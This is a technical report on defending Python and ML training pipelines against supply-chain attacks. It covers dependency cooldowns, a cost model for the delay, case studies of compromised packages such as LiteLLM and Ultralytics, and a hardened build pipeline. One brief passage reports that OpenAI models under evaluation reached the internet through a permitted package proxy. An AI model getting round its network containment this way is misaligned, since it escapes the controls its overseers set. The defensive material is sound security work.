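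Fewer projects use cooldowns. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found 1,462 active projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, among GitHub's 10,000 most-starred projects. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the feature came out, 135 of them (9.2%) had set a cooldown. The rate for Python packages was 13.6% (22 of 162), but the researchers found no robust difference between package systems.

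Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one. None of the 135 projects had dropped the feature entirely by the end of the study. A few removed it for a while because it didn't yet support a package system or because they suspected it was blocking updates.

Seven days was the most common delay, used in 64% of the settings that specified a general one. That doesn't show that seven is the right number, because some of the agreement may reflect what security checkers accept. At least 43 projects added a cooldown after a warning from a checker such as zizmor, which Nesbitt notes flags any delay under seven days by default. In July 2026 GitHub made three days the default for all Dependabot users. Tanaka and colleagues say their study can't establish that either period is best.

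### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

Paterson's main objection is moral. He thinks a cooldown works because people who haven't set one install the malicious release first, get hacked and raise the alarm, which wouldn't happen if everybody waited.

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a forum thread about the essay, one commenter replies that scanning parties detected recent attacks such as the one on LiteLLM, and that although there were victims, the discovery didn't depend on them. PyPI's account partly supports this. Security researchers regularly scan new packages for PyPI, and reports from a trusted group can quarantine a project automatically. But for LiteLLM in March 2026, PyPI also received 13 reports from what it calls concerned users. It doesn't say how they noticed the problem, and the malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times before they were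 quarantined.

The reply is convincing for popular packages, which many companies have a reason to scan, but weaker for a small data-loading library with a few hundred users. A week may pass without any expert looking at the library's new version, and the team can't tell whether this has happened.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the package index holds each release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and its maintainers would get a notice in case they hadn't made it. Debian already holds new packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also protect people who never configure anything. The example team can't impose one on PyPI, but its frozen mirror has much the same effect on its own builds.

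### Delayed fixes and patient attackers

A cooldown also delays security fixes. The usual solution is to exempt them, as Dependabot and Renovate do by default. With pip and uv, the team has to notice the advisory and make the exception by hand, so PyPI recommends using cooldowns together with a vulnerability scanner. A fix published without an advisory will still be delayed the full week.

Attackers could exploit the exception for security fixes. insanitybit describes an attacker who takes over a package, publishes a malicious version and then requests a CVE number for a flaw in the previous version. Update tools would treat the malware as an urgent fix and skip the wait. This takes more effort than an ordinary attack, but a person should still review the changes before approving any release that skips the cooldown.

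The objection hardest to answer with data is that attackers may adapt. The ten attacks Woodruff examined happened when few people waited to update, so they can't show how long attacks would last if most people did. Datadog expects patient attackers to write code that stays inactive until the waiting period ends. Scanners can examine a package without running it, so a delayed trigger doesn't hide the code from them. But such tools catch malware only if they have a rule for the signs it leaves, as Datadog says of its own scanner.

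insanitybit would rather fix the underlying weaknesses, and asks why a build program can read credentials and use the network at the same time. In insanitybit's view, the ten attacks largely relied on stolen keys and on weak permissions, often at build time. The argument favours network isolation, but it doesn't count against waiting as well, because a cooldown costs little to set up.

### A simple model of the best delay

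The trade-off can be put into one formula. Let H(d) be the expected harm from a single update of the lock file with a cooldown of d days:

```text
H(d) = a × q(d) + b × d
```

Here a is the expected harm from malicious releases with no wait, q(d) is the chance that a malicious release is still undetected after d days, and b is the expected harm from each day that fixes are late. The first term shrinks as the team waits longer, and the second grows.

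The inputs here are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose the newest versions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a malicious release, which would cost the company $2 million. Then a is $2,000. If each day without the latest fixes carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of an equally bad break-in, b is $50. For q(d), the curve 1/(1 + 4d/7) fits Woodruff's review quite well. It gives 20% after 7 days and 11% after 14, compared with the two attacks in ten and one in ten that he found. The curve probably overstates the risk after the first day, because people discovered several of the attacks within hours.

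| Cooldown | Harm from malicious releases | Harm from late fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 1 day | $1,273 | $50 | $1,323 |
| 3 days | $737 | $150 | $887 |
| 7 days | $400 | $350 | $750 |
| 14 days | $222 | $700 | $922 |
| 30 days | $110 | $1,500 | $1,610 |

Setting the slope of H(d) to zero gives the best delay:

```text
best d = (7/4) × (√(4a / 7b) − 1)
```

With these inputs, the best cooldown is 6.6 days. The total changes slowly around that point, and at both 3 and 14 days it is less than a quarter above the minimum. So the choice between GitHub's three days and the popular seven matters much less than having a cooldown at all. If a is less than 1.75 times b, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the team shouldn't wait.

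Letting security fixes skip the wait lowers b. If b falls from $50 to $10, the best delay rises to 17 days and total harm drops from $749 to $357, provided no malware gets through the exception. Patient attackers change q(d) instead. If every attack took twice as long to discover, the best delay would rise only to 8.3 days, but the harm would increase by about a third.

### How isolation changes the best delay

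Network isolation reduces both kinds of harm. The best delay depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it does not change if isolation reduces both harms by the same proportion.

| Situation | a | b | Best delay | Harm at best delay | Harm at 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected job | $2,000 | $50 | 6.6 days | $749 | $750 |
| Isolation cuts both by 90% | $200 | $5 | 6.6 days | $75 | $75 |
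| It cuts only a, by 90% | $200 | $50 | 0.9 days | $177 | $390 |
| It cuts a by 90% and b by 98% | $200 | $1 | 17 days | $36 | $47 |

The last row probably fits the example job best. A malicious release runs inside the job, so isolation can only block its outbound connections. An attacker exploiting an accidental flaw usually needs a way in as well, and a training job that accepts no outside requests offers very few. Isolation should therefore reduce the danger of late fixes by a larger factor than the danger of malicious releases, which makes a longer wait before updating reasonable.

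The third row would apply to a team that regularly loads weight files from strangers, because isolation doesn't keep those files out. Such a team should install fixes for PyTorch's loading code immediately, whatever its general cooldown is.

The calculation also depends on where the packages run first. If only the training nodes are isolated, a malicious release can still steal the build machine's credentials, and *a* falls by much less than 90%. With *a* at $1,000 and *b* at $1, the best delay would be 40 days. Ten attacks and invented costs are far too little evidence to recommend such a long delay, but the result suggests that isolating the training nodes doesn't justify a shorter one.

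The team also has to count the time between updates. If it regenerates the lock file once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average for the next update, on top of the 7-day cooldown. The total of 22 days exceeds the 21 that RAND allows for ordinary security updates at its second level. Regenerating the lock file every week cuts the average total to about 10 days without shortening the cooldown.

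## What incident reports show about each control

That model used invented costs because few victims publish theirs. Incident reports don't supply those costs either, but they record how attackers got in, how long a malicious release stayed available and what it took from the machines that ran it. A team can use those facts to work out what isolation, pinning or scanning would have done in each case.

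### A fake PyTorch dependency

PyTorch publishes a nightly test build on its own package server. In December 2022, the Linux build depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch supplied from the same server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. According to PyTorch, PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's server, so people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

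The malicious code ran only if a program imported the triton library, which PyTorch didn't do by default. It then collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files smaller than 99,999 bytes from the user's home folder. A model checkpoint is too large to be collected this way, but a file containing the access key for the checkpoint store is not. PyTorch didn't report the number of victims. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

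The code sent the stolen files to an outside server in encrypted DNS lookups. A training node with no route to the internet could not have reached that server. A firewall that filtered only web traffic might well have let the lookups through. At the 125 bytes per lookup estimated earlier, sending 1,000 files of nearly 100 kB each would take about 800,000 lookups, so a log of outbound traffic should have shown an unusual number of them.

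A hashed lock file made before 25 December would have rejected the fake package, because its contents differed from those of PyTorch's package. But people who use nightly builds to get the latest changes have to regenerate their lock files often, and a file generated during those five days would have recorded the fake package's hash. A cooldown on PyPI packages would have excluded the fake package, though a team would have to exempt PyTorch's own server, since every nightly build is too new to pass.

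Dependency scanning could not have helped during the attack, because there was no advisory to match before PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. Users of the stable releases weren't affected.

PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name on PyPI. The example company could do the same for its private `chat-cleaner` package. It could also make its frozen mirror the only package source for builds, so pip never selects between two servers.

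### Ultralytics

On 4 December 2024, an attacker exploited a weakness in the automated GitHub build for Ultralytics' popular Python library, which recognises objects in images. The project's own release process then published version 8.3.41 with code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the injected code to a cache that the build reused.

Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the malicious version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42, published the next day, was also malicious and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, using an old access token that nobody had revoked. The first, 8.3.45, was available for about eight hours.

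Version 8.3.45 sent each machine's environment variables to a free web service that records incoming requests. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, were able to read what had arrived there. The service kept only 100 requests per address, and the Linux address reached that number in 43 seconds. Each run of the malware sent two requests, so these came from 50 runs:

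| Where the malware ran | Runs |
|---|---|
| GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds | 44 |
| Amazon SageMaker | 4 |
| Google Colab, a service for running notebooks, with a GPU | 2 |

The first request arrived less than three minutes after the release, so automated builds had installed and run the new version before anyone could have read a warning. But the sample covers only the earliest 43 seconds, so it probably overstates the share of automated builds among the victims.

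If the four SageMaker runs were training jobs, SageMaker's network isolation setting would have prevented them from sending anything. The setting would also have kept the miner out, because the package had to download it. On an isolated node the download fails, and the job may crash or continue without the miner. Many real victims lost more than computing time. Google Colab banned some users for "suspected abusive activity" after the miner ran in their accounts.

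A lock file from before 4 December would have protected a team that didn't regenerate it that week. Checking attestations, the signed records of how a release reached PyPI, would have caught only the 7 December releases, which had none. The 4 and 5 December releases came through the project's normal workflow and had genuine attestations. PyPI's staff point to the missing attestations as a warning sign that tools could look for at installation.

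### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Telnyx

The attacks of March 2026 began with Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, which several of the accuracy tests examined. According to Aqua Security (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub build system in late February. After the first disclosure on 1 March, the company replaced its credentials over several days rather than all at once. GitHub's advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) suggests that an attacker with a still-valid token could have stolen the new credentials as the company issued them.

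Many projects run Trivy through a GitHub action, a ready-made build step that projects call by tag or commit ID. On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action to malicious code. The code searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials before running the normal scan, so the build still produced the expected scan results.

The stolen credentials gave the attackers access to other projects. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack from one project to the next.

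| Date | What the attackers changed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy 0.69.4, as a program and as container images | About 3 hours |
| 19–20 March | 76 of 77 tags of `trivy-action` | About 12 hours |
| 19 March | All 7 tags of `setup-trivy`, a related action | About 4 hours |
| 20 March | Dozens of JavaScript packages on npm | Not stated |
| 22–23 March | Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | About 10 hours |
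| 23 March | Two actions and two editor extensions from the security company Checkmarx | Not stated |
| 24 March | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| 27 March | Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 3 hours 42 minutes |

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their builds for flaws, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names that scanning step as the probable origin of the attack. PyPI likewise attributes the malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx, a library for phone calls and messages, to an access token exposed through Trivy.

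### What the controls would have done about Trivy

Pinning protected everyone who named a Trivy image by digest or called the Trivy action by a recent commit ID. A GitHub feature that locks releases once they are published protected 0.35.0, the only tag the attackers didn't move. Aqua had turned the feature on about two weeks before the attack.

Pinning `trivy-action` to a commit from before 9 April 2025 did not protect a project, because until then the action called `setup-trivy` by tag. The project ran the correct `trivy-action` code, which then fetched the malicious version of `setup-trivy`. Older pins were therefore less safe than newer ones, even though both were exact. This is the same partial pinning problem that occurs in Python environments, but in a build system.

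Network isolation would have been less reliable. The malware first tried to upload what it found to a server the attackers controlled, and a list of permitted destinations would have blocked that. If the upload failed and the build had supplied a suitable GitHub token, the malware put the stolen data in a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Build machines are usually allowed to reach GitHub, and blocking it would stop the build from working, so a team has to close this route by limiting what the token can do.

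The attackers got in through the dependency scanner. A scanner only needs to read the software it checks, but it often runs in a build step that also holds credentials for publishing packages. The example team can avoid this risk by running its scanner from an image pinned by digest, in a separate job with no secrets.

The public record of the attack, CVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), appeared at 21:47 UTC on 23 March, four days after the tags moved and 13 hours before the malicious LiteLLM release. A project that saw the record immediately could still have replaced its publishing tokens in time, but only by working overnight.

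### Two counts of LiteLLM downloads

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours 32 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company that raised the alarm publicly, reports 46,996 in 46 minutes. The figures differ mainly because the counts end at different times.

FutureSearch counted downloads from the first upload at 10:39 UTC until 11:25, when it believed PyPI had quarantined the package. According to PyPI, the first malware report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, and the quarantine came 1 hour 12 minutes after that, at about 13:10. FutureSearch's count therefore ended about half an hour before the first report.

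Other sources also disagree about the time. LiteLLM wrote that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, listed the quarantine time as 13:38 in an alert.

| Source | Quarantine (UTC) | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 11:20 | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
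| PyPI | About 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| NHS Digital | 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |

PyPI's account is the most credible because its staff carried out the quarantine. It also fits the timeline in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, in which Callum McMahon of FutureSearch opened the public disclosure at 11:48. PyPI received its first report about ten minutes later.

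The two download counts are compatible. FutureSearch's figure averages about 1,020 downloads a minute. The remaining 72,000 or so in PyPI's total came over the next 106 minutes, at about 680 a minute. The rate may have fallen because people had started hearing about the attack, but neither source explains the drop.

PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned comes from the same total. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or around 1,700 a minute. At that rate, it would have about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. The share is 53% if the normal rate is 15 million a week and 39% if it is 20 million. The same calculation for FutureSearch's 46 minutes gives 60%, so the estimate depends on the period chosen.

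These figures can overstate the number of victims, because one automated build can download a package hundreds of times a day and researchers download malware to study it. They can also understate it, because a company's caching proxy may download a file once and supply it to hundreds of builds.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000, more than three times the number of downloads. Caching could explain some of the gap, but the entry deserves little weight because it is an AI-generated summary.

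### What the controls would have done about LiteLLM and Telnyx

The LiteLLM malware collected cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes credentials. It ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component in version 1.82.7, and whenever Python started in version 1.82.8, so the later version could steal credentials even if a project had LiteLLM installed but never used it.

A lock file made before the attack was enough to prevent this. FutureSearch found signs of this protection in the download records. The safe versions were downloaded more often with uv, which uses lock files by default, and the malicious ones more often with pip. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces a statement from LiteLLM's developers that their official Docker image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies.

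Few projects could rely on their dependencies' version constraints for protection. FutureSearch checked 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% allowed the malicious versions.

| The package's rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Malicious versions allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum version, but above 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
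| Maximum version below 1.82.7 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

Libraries have good reason to leave their version rules loose, so the protection has to come from the application's own lock file.

On an isolated node, the malware would have run and collected whatever it could read, but its upload would have failed. One of the addresses it used contained LiteLLM's name, so someone approving destinations by eye might have allowed it. An allowlist written in advance would not have included it.

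Even without internet access, if the malware found a Kubernetes access token with enough rights, it could have spread by starting privileged containers on other nodes. The example team can prevent this by turning off the pods' Kubernetes tokens.

PyPA's advisory came about three hours after the quarantine, so scanning could only show afterwards which images had contained the malware.

The Telnyx releases three days later show that response time depends partly on luck. PyPI quarantined them automatically, but this took over an hour longer than for LiteLLM. The malware ran when a program imported the library, but it had to download the part that stole credentials from an outside server, so a network-isolated machine would never have received that part. A lock file from the day before would have kept the malicious releases out entirely. A scan would have come too late, as with LiteLLM.

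### LiteLLM's second attack

LiteLLM's developers strengthened their release process after March, but on 21 October that process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and container registries. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with a signing method that doesn't need one.

Signature verification would not have blocked the October image, because the signature was genuine, but teams that had pinned an older image by digest were safe.

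The malware stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely. Both functions need an outbound connection, so isolation would have limited the damage, much as in March. Customers with LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

The shortest of these attacks lasted under an hour. It compromised `agent-framework`, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that a malicious version appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026 and another at 21:08, and that both were gone by about 21:30.

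Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got in. The malicious version 1.26.1 had no matching release in Microsoft's code repository, and it came only as a wheel, although the project normally also publishes a source distribution. This suggests the attacker uploaded it directly to PyPI. A reviewer who compared the old and new lock files could have noticed the missing source distribution, but would have needed to know that the project normally publishes one.

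The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, so it would get roughly 220 in 55 minutes. Perhaps 100 of those would be of the newest version if its users behave like LiteLLM's. The malware sent the data it collected to the same free web service that the Ultralytics attacker had used. Read and colleagues at Wiz confirmed that the service had captured at most 50 requests. A single machine could have sent several of them, because the malware ran each time Python started.

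The malware looked for data that a training team would worry about exposing: Hugging Face access tokens, configuration files in folders that containers often use, and the credentials that Azure's metadata service gives to each machine, including those for Azure's machine-learning services. It sent all of this in one web request and did not retry or use another route if the request failed.

Any list of permitted destinations that left out that web service would therefore have stopped the theft, as would a lock file made before 20:35. A one-day cooldown on new releases would also have prevented it, because the attack lasted only about 55 minutes. A scanner probably would not have, because few teams scan more than once a day.

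Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that the attack affected only the main `agent-framework` package, not its companion packages. Microsoft closed the project's public repository as a precaution and, as of 25 November, had no date for reopening it. A team that installs directly from a public repository cannot rebuild its image while the repository is closed unless it has kept its own copy.

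### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source system for spreading machine-learning work over many machines. The attacks described above relied on a victim installing something, but attackers could take over a Ray cluster just by connecting to it, because its job-submission interface ran any code it received without checking who sent it. Ray's developers intended it for trusted private networks, much as PyTorch's developers did with the links between training nodes.

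In March 2024 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, its name for a campaign against exposed Ray clusters. The attacks had been going on since at least September 2023. Oligo found thousands of Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Attackers had used many of them to mine cryptocurrency and had gained access to passwords, cloud keys and, in some cases, the models and data on the machines.

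In November 2025 Oligo reported that the attacks had returned. It now counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, which is the number of possible targets, not victims. Infected clusters were also searching for others to infect.

Basic network isolation prevents this attack. The attacker's connection can't reach a cluster that is in a private subnet with no public address, or one behind a firewall that admits only the company's own machines. The people affected needed only the private network that Ray's documentation already assumed.

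Pinning did not help, because the Ray version the team pinned had the open interface. Scanning also did little. The missing check is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but the company behind Ray disputed that it was a vulnerability, so several scanners and databases left it out. A team's scans could have come back clean for months while its cluster was open.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet through a package proxy that they were permitted to use.

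The incident did not involve an outsider's package, so neither a pinned image digest nor a lock file would have made a difference. The network rules allowed traffic through the proxy, so an isolation test that only checks whether a node can reach an outside address directly would have passed.

OpenAI also moved to training on stored web content, without live internet access. A model that learns to use the web can then read saved pages from a server inside the boundary, on the same principle as a frozen mirror, so the training job no longer needs a route to the websites themselves. However, somebody has to collect the pages beforehand, the model can't visit a page that nobody saved, and the copies gradually go out of date.

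Tightening OpenAI's environments delayed its research, and many workloads were still paused in August. The example company wouldn't have the burden of collecting web pages, because its fine-tuning job reads only a fixed set of conversations.

### The cases against the controls

The table below assumes that each control was correctly configured on the machine that ran the malicious code. This overstates how much isolation protects in practice, because many of these attacks hit build machines, which teams often leave connected to the internet even after isolating the training nodes. "Pinning" means using a hashed lock file, an image digest or a full commit ID from before the attack.

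| Case | Network isolation | Pinning | Dependency scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Blocks the theft, if name lookups can't get out | Prevents | Too late |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Blocks the miner and the theft | Prevents | Too late |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Limits: stolen data could leave through GitHub | Prevents, except with some old commit IDs | Too late, and the scanner was the entry point |
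| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Blocks the theft, but not spread inside a cluster | Prevents | Too late |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | Blocks the main part of the malware from arriving | Prevents | Too late |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Limits: blocks theft and remote control over the internet | Prevents; a signature check alone does not | Too late |
| `agent-framework`, November 2026 | Blocks the theft | Prevents | Too late |
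| Ray clusters, 2023–2025 | Prevents | Does nothing | Unreliable: several scanners left the flaw out |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Failed through a permitted route | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Pinning looks better here than in the table of threats near the start, where it only limited malicious releases, because these rows apply to a team that pinned before the attack. A team that regenerates its lock file once a week at a random time has about a 1.5% chance of doing so during a window like LiteLLM's 2 hours 32 minutes in March. The chance is 7% for the 12 hours of Ultralytics 8.3.41 and about 70% for the five days of torchtriton.

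Scanning comes out badly in the table because seven of the nine cases involve malicious releases or moved tags, which a scanner detects only after someone else has found them. Scanning is mainly meant to find accidental flaws in old packages, and a package's developers seldom publish a report when someone breaks in through such a flaw. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether scanning is worthwhile.

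### Attacks that nobody reports

Incident reports are a biased sample because an attack that a control stopped usually leaves nothing to report. If the example team's isolated node had run the `agent-framework` malware, the upload would have failed, the malware would have ignored the error and the training job would have continued. Nobody would have reported the attack, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed it. We can therefore learn from incident reports how a control fails, as in OpenAI's case, but not how often it succeeds.

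The LiteLLM download figures are a partial exception. If about 258,000 installs took place during the attack and 119,000 were of the malicious versions, about 139,000 were of safe ones, or between about 107,000 and 183,000 given the range in LiteLLM's weekly installs. Not all of these came from lock files, since some projects had set a maximum version for other reasons. Even so, the figure roughly measures how often fixed versions kept malware out, and there is no comparable figure for isolation.

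The attacks that became public were also unusually easy to notice. Google's bans alerted Ultralytics users to the mining, which was noticeable because it used a lot of computing power. A bug in LiteLLM 1.82.8 made it start copies of itself until the machine was overwhelmed, and FutureSearch credits that bug with making the attack visible. Without the bug, the same malware might have remained on PyPI for days.

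The reports on malicious packages list what the code could collect, but rarely what attackers later did with it. None of them documents the theft of a model's weights or a training set. Such thefts may be rare, since most of this malware looked for small files and passwords. But an attacker with a stolen storage key can download a checkpoint weeks later from somewhere else, and the checkpoint's owner has little reason to disclose the theft.

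Attackers may adapt to isolation, as they may to cooldowns. The `agent-framework` malware had only one route out, which was enough because most of its targets had open internet access. The Trivy malware already had a second route through GitHub. If more training clusters allowed traffic only to listed destinations, attackers would probably put more effort into using the hosts that are commonly listed.

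Teams could easily improve the evidence on isolation. An incident report usually lists the addresses that the malware contacted, and a team that logs refused connections at its firewall can search the log for them. A match would mean that the malicious code ran inside the boundary and tried to connect out. A few dozen such matches, published even anonymously, would provide more evidence about isolation than another report from a company that didn't have it.

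## A worked pipeline that combines the three controls

The incident reports support the use of pinning and isolation, and the example company also wants scanning to catch accidental flaws. But the three controls interfere with each other. An isolated cluster can't download the advisories that scanning needs, and a pinned image doesn't receive fixes.

The pipeline below splits the work between five places so that a package's code never runs with access to both the internet and valuable credentials.

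| Place | Network access | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Locking machine | PyPI, through the caching proxy | No credentials of value |
| Build machine | Frozen mirror, internal registry | A login that can upload only to a staging area |
| Scan job | None | The image as a file, a copy of the advisories |
| Release job | NVIDIA's registry, internal registry, signing service | The signing key, the login for the release area |
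| Training nodes | Each other, checkpoint store, internal registry | Conversations, weights, one storage role |

### Choosing the base image and locking the packages

The release job copies the base image into the company's registry, using the tool crane:

```bash
BASE=$(crane digest nvcr.io/nvidia/pytorch:26.02-py3)
crane copy nvcr.io/nvidia/pytorch@$BASE registry.internal/base/pytorch:26.02
```

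The first line looks up the digest that NVIDIA's tag points to now. The second copies that exact image, and the copy keeps the same digest. The team applies a cooldown here too, picking a release that has been out for at least a week.

On the locking machine, an engineer starts a throwaway container from this copy and runs two commands:

```bash
python -m pip install --dry-run --report plan.json \
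    --only-binary :all: --uploaded-prior-to P7D -r requirements.in

jq -r '.install[] | "\(.metadata.name)==\(.metadata.version) --hash=sha256:\(.download_info.archive_info.hashes.sha256)"' \
    plan.json > requirements.txt
```

`--dry-run` makes pip plan an installation without carrying it out, and `--report` saves the plan, including each file's hash. The next two options exclude source distributions and apply the seven-day cooldown. `requirements.in` contains the dozen packages the team chose. The `jq` command turns the plan into a requirements file with hashes.

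pip leaves out anything that the base image already has in a suitable version, so NVIDIA's PyTorch should not appear in the result. If `torch` does appear, some package needs a version that the base image lacks, and the team should change one or the other. Once a second person has reviewed what changed since the last lock file, somebody copies the listed files to the frozen mirror.

### Installing without production credentials

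The build machine uses this Dockerfile:

```dockerfile
FROM registry.internal/base/pytorch@sha256:<digest from the first step>
COPY requirements.txt /tmp/requirements.txt
RUN python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary :all: \
    --index-url https://pypi.internal/simple -r /tmp/requirements.txt
COPY train/ /opt/train/
USER 1000
```

`FROM` names the base image by digest. The first `COPY` adds the lock file, and `RUN` uses the mirror to install exactly the files that the lock file lists. The second `COPY` adds the company's training code, and `USER` makes the container run as an ordinary user instead of root.

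```bash
docker buildx build --provenance=true --metadata-file build.json \
    --push -t registry.internal/staging/finetune:run-12 .
DIGEST=$(jq -r '."containerimage.digest"' build.json)
```

`--provenance=true` attaches a record of how the build ran, `--push` uploads the image to the staging area, and the last line reads the finished image's digest from `build.json`. The training cluster can't pull from staging. A malicious package that escaped from the build would have access to a login for uploading unapproved images, but not to any customer conversations.

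### Scanning with a scanner that holds no secrets

The March attackers reached LiteLLM through its scanner, so the scanner needs the same treatment as any other dependency. The team pins it by digest and gives it no cloud or publishing credentials. Trivy can also read an image from a file, so it doesn't even need a login for the registry:

```bash
crane pull registry.internal/staging/finetune@$DIGEST scan/image.tar

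docker run --rm --network none \
    -v "$PWD/scan:/scan" -v "$PWD/trivy-cache:/root/.cache/trivy" \
    registry.internal/tools/trivy@sha256:<approved digest> \
    image --input /scan/image.tar --scanners vuln --skip-db-update \
    --severity CRITICAL --ignore-unfixed --exit-code 1
```

The build system runs the first command and passes the file to the scanner. `--rm` deletes the scanner's container afterwards, and `--network none` removes its network access. The two `-v` options give the scanner the image file and the advisory data. `--scanners vuln` limits the search to vulnerabilities, and `--skip-db-update` stops Trivy from trying to download newer data. The last line makes the step fail if a critical flaw has a fix. A second run saves the image's SBOM if the options after `--input /scan/image.tar` are replaced with `--format cyclonedx --output /scan/image.cdx.json`.

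pip-audit checks the lock file separately, on a connected machine without secrets, using the command given earlier for hashed files. It has no option to fail only on flaws that have a fix, but PyPA shows how to get the same effect by filtering its JSON output.

pip-audit is a Python package with dependencies of its own, so it should have its own hashed lock file and container. PyPA's sample GitHub configuration calls the pip-audit action by the tag `v1.1.0`. PyPI advises using commit IDs instead.

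New scanner versions can wait a week like other packages, but the advisory data must be updated daily. Each scan should also include a test file that lists PyTorch 2.5.1, and the build should stop if the scanner doesn't report its known flaw. This catches an empty database or a broken scanner. The test wouldn't have exposed the March malware, but without credentials or network access, the malware would have had little to steal and no way to send it out.

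### Signing the image and starting the job

If both scans pass, the release job copies the image to the release area and signs it there with cosign, a signing tool:

```bash
crane copy registry.internal/staging/finetune@$DIGEST \
    registry.internal/train/finetune:run-12
cosign sign --yes --key awskms:///alias/image-signing \
    registry.internal/train/finetune@$DIGEST
```

`--key` specifies a key in Amazon's key service, which signs without releasing the key, and `--yes` skips cosign's confirmation prompt. The release job never runs the image, so no package in the image can use the key.

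The job's pod settings then include these lines:

```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: train
    image: registry.internal/train/finetune@sha256:<signed digest>
    command: ["python", "/opt/train/run.py"]
    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
    volumeMounts:
    - name: scratch
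      mountPath: /tmp
  volumes:
  - name: scratch
    emptyDir: {}
```

The second line keeps the Kubernetes token out of the pod. `image` names the signed image by digest, and `command` starts the training script. The three security settings prevent the job from running as root or gaining extra privileges, and make the installed software read-only. The remaining lines provide an empty temporary folder.

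The network policy shown earlier applies to this pod. The policy doesn't need a rule for the registry, because the node pulls the image before the container starts. An admission rule checks the image's signature. The team should test this step inside the isolated cluster, since cosign may try to download verification data from the internet.

### Rescanning for a cluster that can't fetch advisories

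An image that passes on release day may have a known flaw a week later. The cluster doesn't need advisories for the team to find out, because the image can't change. A connected machine outside the cluster can rescan the stored SBOM every day:

```bash
trivy sbom --format json --output today.json <image digest>.cdx.json
```

The SBOM's file name contains the image digest, so the team can see which running jobs a new flaw affects. The team should compare each day's result only with earlier results from the same SBOM, since a scan of the image itself may differ. The machine also runs `pip-audit -s osv` on the stored lock files to catch malicious releases that PyPI has deleted.

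Some companies don't allow the build area to contact outside services either. They need a scanner that works from a local copy of the advisories:

| Tool | Local copy of the advisories |
|---|---|
| Trivy | Yes, with `--skip-db-update` |
| OSV-Scanner | Yes, in its offline mode |
| Grype | Yes, after `grype db import` loads a downloaded file |
| Safety | Yes, according to the company |
| pip-audit | No, but it can query an internal OSV server |

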